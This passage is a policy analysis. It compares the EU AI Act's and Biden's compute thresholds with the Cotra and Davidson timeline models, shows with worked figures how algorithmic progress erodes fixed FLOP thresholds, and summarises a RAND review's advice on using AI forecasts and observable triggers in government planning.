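The AI Act's recitals, the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law, call training computation one of the relevant approximations of what a model can do. The European Commission said that 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would cover the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Biden's order gives no reason for 10<sup>26</sup>, which was to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own conditions. No publicly known model had reached that figure.

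Neither text cites a timeline or takeoff model, and the numbers make it unlikely that either threshold came from one. Cotra's lowest anchor has a median of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, a thousand times the European threshold. In Davidson's central case, AI can perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks only after a training run of 10<sup>32</sup> effective FLOP. European legislators were separating the strongest existing models from weaker ones, whereas Cotra and Davidson were estimating what much stronger future systems would need. Both approaches assume that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, but that idea was widely accepted in machine learning by 2023 and need not have come from Cotra or Davidson.

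The thresholds also leave out something that both models include. They count FLOP rather than effective compute, so they take no account of algorithmic progress. Bengio and colleagues report that algorithms have been improving two- to sixfold a year. Suppose a certain dangerous ability requires 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2026. The computation needed for the same ability in 2030 would be:

At twofold progress a year: 10<sup>25</sup> / 2<sup>4</sup> ≈ 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

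At threefold: 10<sup>25</sup> / 3<sup>4</sup> ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

At sixfold: 10<sup>25</sup> / 6<sup>4</sup> ≈ 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP

In all three cases a developer could build the model well below the threshold. Bengio and colleagues warn regulators about this but understate it. They write that progress at the upper end of current estimates could cut the computation required 10- to 100-fold by 2030, which is consistent with two- or threefold progress a year. Sixfold progress a year would cut it nearly 1,300-fold over the same period.

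The largest training runs also keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. If they grow fivefold a year, the largest run goes from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 17 months. European legislators anticipated both problems and let the Commission change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, add other measures of capability, and designate models below the threshold. Developers can also argue that a model above the threshold is safe enough to be exempt from the extra duties.

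Sarma and colleagues agree that compute thresholds are appealing, because a government may find it easier to observe computation than capability. But they call the thresholds crude, because the same amount of computation can produce models of very different ability, developers may design training runs to stay just under the limit, and outsiders often can't verify the figures. They would use thresholds only alongside direct tests of what a model can do.

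Governments probably find this kind of number easiest to adopt because companies can comply with it, which they can't do with a median forecast of 2050 or a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. A company can calculate its FLOP before it trains a model, and a court can decide whether the total exceeds 10<sup>25</sup>.

### RAND's advice

Sarma and colleagues wrote their 2026 review mainly for American officials. They mention in their summary that decision-makers underuse forecasts, but cite no study there. They partly blame bare probabilities that don't show which action would help. They also mention that Cotra's and Davidson's models are shaping expectations in research, industry and government, but give no example of an official who relied on either. Cotra and Kokotajlo commented on drafts of the review, so Sarma and colleagues had access to people who might have known of such an official.

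The simulated AI crises that RAND ran in 2024 provide some evidence that beliefs about timing could affect policy. Participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined human-level AI and how much time they thought they had. But these were only simulations, and they don't show whether a model, a story or a colleague's opinion would be most likely to change someone's belief about the time available.

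The review's main advice is to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than treat them as single predictions to plan around. Military planners plan for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible, would matter enormously and would be hard to handle without preparation. Sarma and colleagues want agencies to treat the early arrival of human-level AI the same way.

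They also suggest asking conditional questions. An official would learn more from how a timeline changes under different levels of investment, or with and without an international agreement, than from the timeline alone. The AI Futures Project has made forecasts of this kind, estimating how much various waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

The comparison with Taiwan has a limit. A defence ministry can use a list of plausible and terrible scenarios to decide what to prepare for, but its budget is fixed, and it can't decide how much to spend on each scenario without at least a rough judgement of how likely each one is. The paper partly recognises this when it warns that pointing to catastrophic risks can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending.

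Sarma and colleagues would therefore tie some decisions to observable events rather than dates. Officials would base security measures on what AI can do in tests, even before a company releases it. Governments could wait for signs of job losses before helping displaced workers, if they had built the programmes in advance. Officials would reconsider plans that assume a long timeline if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own or automated more than half of AI research.

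The last trigger is a quantity that Davidson's simulation and the AI Futures Model both calculate. Officials could use the models to decide what to watch, even if they didn't trust the dates the models predict. They would then need to measure that quantity. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that the most informative data on automated research belongs to the AI companies, which may be reluctant to share it because of competition and possible regulation.
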